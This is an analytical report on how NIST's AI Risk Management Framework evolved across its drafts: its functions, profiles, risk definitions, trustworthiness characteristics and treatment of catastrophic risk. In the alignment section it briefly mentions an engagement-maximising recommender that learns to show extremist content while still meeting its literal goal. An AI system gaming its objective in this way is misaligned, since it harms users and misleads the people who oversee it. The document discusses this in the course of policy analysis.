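| Reviewer | Suggestion | Initial draft, March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| BSA | A Map category for technical attributes, such as what the system predicts and from which data | A new category covers the system's task and the selection of data |
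| BSA | A Govern category for impact assessments | No separate category, but NIST encourages teams to document impacts and review them periodically |
| Future of Life Institute | Document the context and the system's capabilities, as well as understanding them | Adopted for context, "as appropriate", but not for capabilities |
| Alliance for Automotive Innovation | List and quantify benefits under Map and Measure | Map includes examining benefits; Measure does not |
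| Alliance for Automotive Innovation | Give relevant laws and standards for each subcategory | Not adopted |
| Baeza-Yates and colleagues | Cover automated decision-making systems even if they do not use AI | Not adopted; NIST defined AI as processes that learn from data |
| ITI | Consider adversarial influence on AI systems | Adopted, according to ITI, which asked for more detail |

When version 1.0 appeared, BSA (2023) said that the document built on BSA's own framework for managing bias. The new Map category is consistent with that claim, but NIST could also have developed the category from its other sources.

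## What had changed by the time AI RMF 1.0 appeared?

Over thirteen months, two drafts and two more workshops, the eight-page outline grew into a document with 42 numbered pages. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) kept the four functions and the profiles, dropped the Implementation Tiers, and added an account of trustworthy AI. The initial draft omitted the concept paper's passage on catastrophic risk and alignment, and the second draft included a quite different sentence about catastrophic risk.

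| Element | Concept paper, December 2021 | Initial draft, March 2022 | Second draft, August 2022 | Version 1.0, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of functions | Map, Measure, Manage, Govern | Same | Govern, Map, Measure, Manage | Same as second draft |
| Categories | 12 | 16 | 19 | 19 |
| Subcategories | None | 44 | 60 | 72 |
| – Govern | None | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| – Map | None | 16 | 18 | 18 |
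| – Measure | None | 7 | 18 | 22 |
| – Manage | None | 8 | 9 | 13 |
| Implementation Tiers | Proposed in one sentence | Omitted, with comments invited | Absent | Absent |
| Profiles | Three sentences | Short definition; development deferred | Use-case and temporal profiles | Cross-sectoral profiles added |
| Definition of risk | Good or bad consequences | Negative influence only | Good or bad consequences | Good or bad consequences |
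| Audience | Three primary groups, plus people at risk of harm | Four stakeholder groups | "AI actors" across the life cycle | "AI actors" across the life cycle |
| Trustworthiness | No list | Twelve items in three classes | Seven characteristics | Seven characteristics, reordered |
| Catastrophic risk | A matter to consider | Not mentioned | Stop until mitigated | Stop until managed |
| Alignment of advanced AI | Named as a need | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

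### The functions

NIST moved Govern from last place to first in the second draft. It gave no reason, but the most likely one is that Govern had become the recommended first step. In March, NIST had said that organisations could perform the functions in any order "assuming a governance structure is in place". By August it was advising most users to put the outcomes in Govern in place and then start with Map. The sentence introducing the Core still listed the functions in the old order, so NIST may have made the change late in drafting.

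AI RMF 1.0 still describes governance as a continual requirement, which was NIST's reason for listing it last in the Concept Paper. It also explains that Govern applies to an organisation's risk management as a whole, while the other three functions can apply to a particular system. A bank with forty AI systems could therefore write most of its governance policies once, but would need to map each system separately.

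Measure grew the most, from seven subcategories to 22. In the initial draft, a single subcategory covered accuracy, privacy, safety, bias and several other properties. NIST gave most of these their own subcategories in the second draft, and in version 1.0 it added one on transparency and accountability. Between those two versions, it added four subcategories each to Govern, Measure and Manage. Map stayed at 18, although NIST rewrote several of its subcategories.

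Not every addition made the framework stricter. The initial draft included the outcome that a system's benefits "outweigh the risks". The nearest outcome in version 1.0 is that the organisation determines whether the system achieves its purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed. A company could meet this outcome and still go ahead with a system whose risks exceeded its benefits, which would have failed the draft's test. Version 1.0 does include a firmer outcome under Measure, that the organisation demonstrates that the system is safe and that the remaining negative risk is within the organisation's tolerance. But where no law or established guideline sets that tolerance, NIST leaves the organisation to define a reasonable one.

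NIST also narrowed what organisations had to measure and respond to. The initial draft referred to all the risks on an organisation's list, but the second draft referred only to "the most significant" ones. In UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), Barrett, Hendrycks and three colleagues objected that it could be worthwhile and cheap to reduce several smaller risks too. Version 1.0 met this objection only in part. Measurement starts with the most significant risks, which implies that it continues to others, but organisations plan responses only to risks they consider high priority.

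Three changes in version 1.0 answer complaints that NIST had left open in the drafts:

- Measure now includes a way for "end users and impacted communities" to report problems and appeal outcomes. A rejected job applicant no longer has to count as a user of the hiring tool.
- Manage has new outcomes on recovering from previously unknown risks and on telling affected communities about incidents. This is some of what ITI had wanted from a "Respond" function.
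- NIST accepted that systems which interact directly with people may deserve a different priority from those that don't, as ITI had repeatedly asked. It added the necessary warning that the latter can still have consequences for safety or society.

Map also became a better fit for general-purpose models. The Berkeley researchers had joined others in calling for plurals such as "uses" and "purposes" in their April and September letters. Version 1.0 uses "intended purposes" and "tasks", and organisations are expected to specify the system's scope but no longer to narrow it. NIST also adopted the researchers' suggestion to mention abuse and misuse in its discussion of security.

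### The Tiers and the profiles

In the initial draft, NIST said it had left out the Implementation Tiers but might add them later if stakeholders found them helpful. Barrett and colleagues advised against adding them because they doubted that many users would find the Tiers very valuable and thought readers might confuse them with the risk tiers in the EU's proposed AI Act.

The second reason is stronger. The EU's tiers sort AI systems by the danger of their use, whereas NIST's would have rated an organisation's ability to manage risk. A hospital supplier could manage risk very well and still sell a product in the EU's high-risk tier, so "high tier" would have meant good risk management under NIST's scheme but a dangerous use under the EU's. The first reason is a prediction, and the researchers offered no evidence for it.

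NIST had argued in the concept paper that Tiers would help an organisation judge, and tell others, whether it had enough people and tools to manage AI risks. Without them, version 1.0 has no common scale for this. Two companies can both report that they have a process for tracking risks, even if one has a full-time team and the other has a spreadsheet that somebody updates once a year. NIST did not explain in the second draft or version 1.0 why it never brought the Tiers back.

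Profiles fill part of the gap. The initial draft defined them briefly and deferred the rest, and the second draft described two types. A use-case profile adapts the Core to one application, such as hiring or fair housing. Temporal profiles apply the Cybersecurity Framework's Current and Target Profiles to AI. But each organisation writes its own target, so reaching it is a poor measure of how the organisation compares with others.

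Version 1.0 added cross-sectoral profiles, which cover models or activities common to many industries. NIST gave the use of large language models as one example. Version 1.0 also added generative AI to an appendix on risks that existing guidance could not handle. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the second draft and version 1.0, which may explain both additions.

NIST did not include a completed profile or a template in version 1.0. It also left out the case studies that Congress had required, though it had suggested in the second draft that these might "eventually" be contributed to an online resource centre. NIST put practical advice in the AI RMF Playbook, an online companion with suggested actions for each subcategory, which replaced the practice guide planned in March.

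### What counts as risk, and whose

The initial draft dropped the concept paper's two-sided definition of risk. It defined risk as the extent to which a potential event "negatively" influences an entity, although it noted a few lines later that some risks can be positive under ISO's vocabulary. In August, NIST returned to defining risk as a composite measure of probability and consequences, where the consequences can be good or bad. It also added a separate definition for harmful events, adapted from a US government circular, in which risk depends on the size and likelihood of the harm.

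Chris McClean of the technology consultancy Avanade, who annotated a copy of NIST's second draft, pointed out that most risk managers do not in practice treat benefits as risks, and asked NIST to explain why it did. NIST kept its definition of risk, which covers benefits as well as harms, but changed some of the wording that depended on it. Version 1.0 warns against trying to eliminate "negative risk" rather than "risk", and adds "negative" in several other places. The addition is clumsy, but the two-sided definition makes it necessary. Version 1.0 also drops sharing a risk from the list of possible responses, leaving mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting it.

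The definition of AI changed more. In March, NIST defined AI as algorithmic processes that learn from data. From August, it used a definition adapted from the OECD and ISO, covering machine-based systems that generate predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. This definition doesn't require learning, so a benefits agency's system of hand-written rules could qualify. That partly meets the ACM members' request to cover automated decisions more broadly.

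NIST twice changed how it grouped the framework's audience. The initial draft had four stakeholder groups. The first, "AI system stakeholders", contained those with the most control over a system, including the people who design, buy and deploy it. The second was operators and evaluators, the third was outside bodies such as advocacy groups and standards organisations, and the fourth was the general public. Barrett and colleagues found the first label confusing because everyone in the diagram was a stakeholder in the system. They also wanted NIST to distinguish a company that develops a model from one that builds an application on top of it.

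In the second draft, NIST sorted people by their tasks across the AI life cycle and called them "AI actors". The same person could now have several roles. Version 1.0 keeps this scheme and recommends that the people who build or use a model should not be the ones who verify and validate it. It also acknowledges that the developer of a pre-trained model and the company deploying it may see different risks.

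Affected people were a "key motivating factor" in the concept paper. In version 1.0 they belong to a separate audience that "informs" the primary one, and NIST's expectations about consulting them are weaker than in the second draft, published in August. The second draft said that Map "necessitates" a diverse internal team and engagement with outsiders, while version 1.0 says only that these "enhance" it. The second draft also had organisations consult affected communities when assessing their measurements. Version 1.0 adds "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so an organisation that tolerates more risk can consult fewer of the people that risk would affect.

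In an appendix to version 1.0, NIST says that the framework's attributes "have remained intact" since work began. That is a generous description, since the list grew from eight attributes in 2021 to ten in the initial draft, mostly because NIST split up longer ones, and NIST added "pro-innovation" in August 2022.

### Trustworthiness

The initial draft filled the largest gap in the concept paper with a three-part scheme based on the October 2021 taxonomy. NIST put accuracy, reliability, robustness and resilience (or security) in a technical class, which, as in the taxonomy, was supposed to need little human judgement. It put explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and managing bias in a socio-technical class, and made fairness, accountability and transparency the guiding principles.

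Barrett and colleagues replied that the boundary did not hold, because people also have to choose the metrics and thresholds for technical characteristics. They were right. A developer can automatically measure the share of tumours a detector misses, but someone still has to decide whether 3% is too many. The researchers also asked why NIST had picked those three principles and not others, such as human oversight.

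NIST dropped the three classes in the second draft and combined most of the items into pairs. In version 1.0, trustworthy AI is:

1. valid and reliable;
2. safe;
3. secure and resilient;
4. accountable and transparent;
5. explainable and interpretable;
6. privacy-enhanced;
7. fair, with harmful bias managed.

The accompanying diagram places validity and reliability beneath the other characteristics, because a system that doesn't work can't be trustworthy. It shows accountability and transparency alongside all the others. NIST now calls every characteristic socio-technical, which accepts the Berkeley researchers' point.

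The new list has its own problems. McClean objected that "accountable" describes the people responsible for a system, since software cannot accept blame, and that managing bias is something people do to a system. NIST kept both characteristics. It also narrowed the definition of safety. In the August draft, a safe system was one that would not, under defined conditions, cause "physical or psychological harm" or endanger life, health, property or the environment. Version 1.0 omits the reference to physical or psychological harm. Psychological harm might still count as a danger to health, but the earlier wording would have been more useful to a company assessing a companion chatbot.

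The characteristics can conflict, and NIST offers no formula for trading them off. For example, an organisation might have to give up some accuracy to protect privacy, and that loss could then affect fairness. In version 1.0, NIST asks organisations to resolve such conflicts transparently and with a justification suited to the context. An auditor can review that justification but has no standard from NIST for judging whether the organisation chose well.

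### Catastrophic risk and alignment

The initial draft still mentioned large-scale harm, giving damage to the financial system or the global supply chain as an example, and noted that some risks might grow in the long term. But it dropped the passage on catastrophic risk and alignment, and in April 2022 Barrett and colleagues asked NIST to restore it, word for word if necessary. They argued that advances in general-purpose models, such as PaLM, had made their 2021 warning about simultaneous failures more pressing. As a precedent, they pointed out that the Cybersecurity Framework refers readers, by way of another document, to a NIST risk assessment guide that already has a rating for a "catastrophic adverse effect" on individuals, organisations or society.

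NIST did not restore the concept paper's passage that gave long-term, improbable, systemic and severe effects as an example of the "unique challenges" of AI. In the second draft, NIST instead wrote that AI's effects, like those of other technologies, could be long- or short-term, high- or low-probability, systemic or localised, and high- or low-impact. NIST kept this list in version 1.0 and still called AI's risks "in many ways unique", but gave examples such as changing training data and failures that are hard to detect.

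Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, had wanted the same paragraph of the second draft to say that AI can have positive impacts "with proper controls". Version 1.0 uses that phrase, saying that AI systems can mitigate inequitable outcomes with proper controls and can worsen them without such controls.

In the second draft, however, NIST added a much blunter sentence, saying that in some cases where a system presents the highest risk, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can sufficiently mitigate the risks. The examples were imminent negative impacts, severe harms already occurring, and cases where "catastrophic risks are present". NIST did not say whether the April letter had prompted the addition. In September, the UC Berkeley researchers urged NIST to keep the sentence, and it did, with some edits.

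NIST made the sentence firmer by changing "some cases" of the "highest risk" to cases of "unacceptable negative risk levels", with catastrophic risk as an example. Every organisation has a highest risk, even if it is trivial, but an unacceptable risk is by definition one it should not take. NIST also loosened the condition for restarting, from risks that are sufficiently "mitigated" to risks that are sufficiently "managed". Managing a risk can mean transferring it to an insurer instead of reducing it, which does not help the victims of a catastrophe. Finally, NIST moved the sentence from the discussion of risk tolerance to the one on prioritisation, a more logical place. McClean had pointed out that priorities come from measuring risks.

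A developer would handle the same risk differently under each version. For example, it might estimate that a flaw in its model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of disabling payment systems at hundreds of banks simultaneously. Under the concept paper, it would consider this risk together with other rare but severe ones, though no action would follow automatically. Under the initial draft, it would ask whether the risk exceeded a threshold, possibly one it had set itself, and if so, whether to build the model at all. Under version 1.0, it should stop if a catastrophic risk is "present".

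NIST defines neither "catastrophic" nor "present". If "present" covers any real possibility of catastrophe, the developer should stop, and so should many others. If it means that a catastrophe is likely or close, the developer can carry on, and the guidance doesn't cover the low-probability events that NIST was concerned about in the concept paper. The wording slightly favours the first reading, since imminent harm is a separate item on the list. But a company under commercial pressure will probably prefer the second, and the text doesn't rule it out.

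The sentence is also outside the Core. The Core's 72 subcategories include outcomes on deciding whether to proceed and on deactivating systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use, but no instruction to stop because of catastrophic risk. The framework is voluntary, so organisations can ignore the sentence. Even so, it is a clearer recommendation than anything in the concept paper, which recommended only that organisations think about such risks.

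Version 1.0 did not bring back alignment in any form. Where NIST writes of aligning with "intended aim and values", it is referring to people's decisions about AI, not the system's behaviour. The nearest practical advice is about being able to shut down or modify a system that deviates from its expected functions, which helps if someone notices the deviation and the system can still be stopped.

The UC Berkeley researchers tried to get part of the idea into the Playbook instead, proposing that organisations ask what perverse behaviour a system's objective could encourage. For instance, a recommendation algorithm designed to maximise engagement may learn to show people extremist content. It would still pass a test of whether it meets its literal goal, because its objective rewards that behaviour. The question would have applied to ordinary products as well as the "ever more powerful" systems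 in the concept paper.

### The framework since 2023

In version 1.0, NIST promised a formal review no later than 2028, but politics brought the revision forward. In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

Only some of the instruction's targets clearly appear in version 1.0. The document does not use the words "misinformation" or "climate". It has an outcome on the environmental impact of training models and mentions sustainability and the planet several times, so the effect of the climate instruction depends on how broadly NIST reads it. Diversity is the clearest target. One category of Govern concerns workforce "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility", and its first outcome, that a diverse team informs decisions, comes from one of the concept paper's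 twelve original categories. NIST could keep the part about different disciplines and delete the part about demographics, but that would weaken the team's purpose, which was to notice harms that a more uniform group might miss.

The plan did not call for changes to the functions or the sentence on catastrophic risk. In August 2026, more than a year later, NIST's online edition of the framework still carried a notice that a revision was in progress. NIST had meanwhile kept adding profiles to the existing text, and in April 2026 it issued a concept note for one on critical infrastructure.
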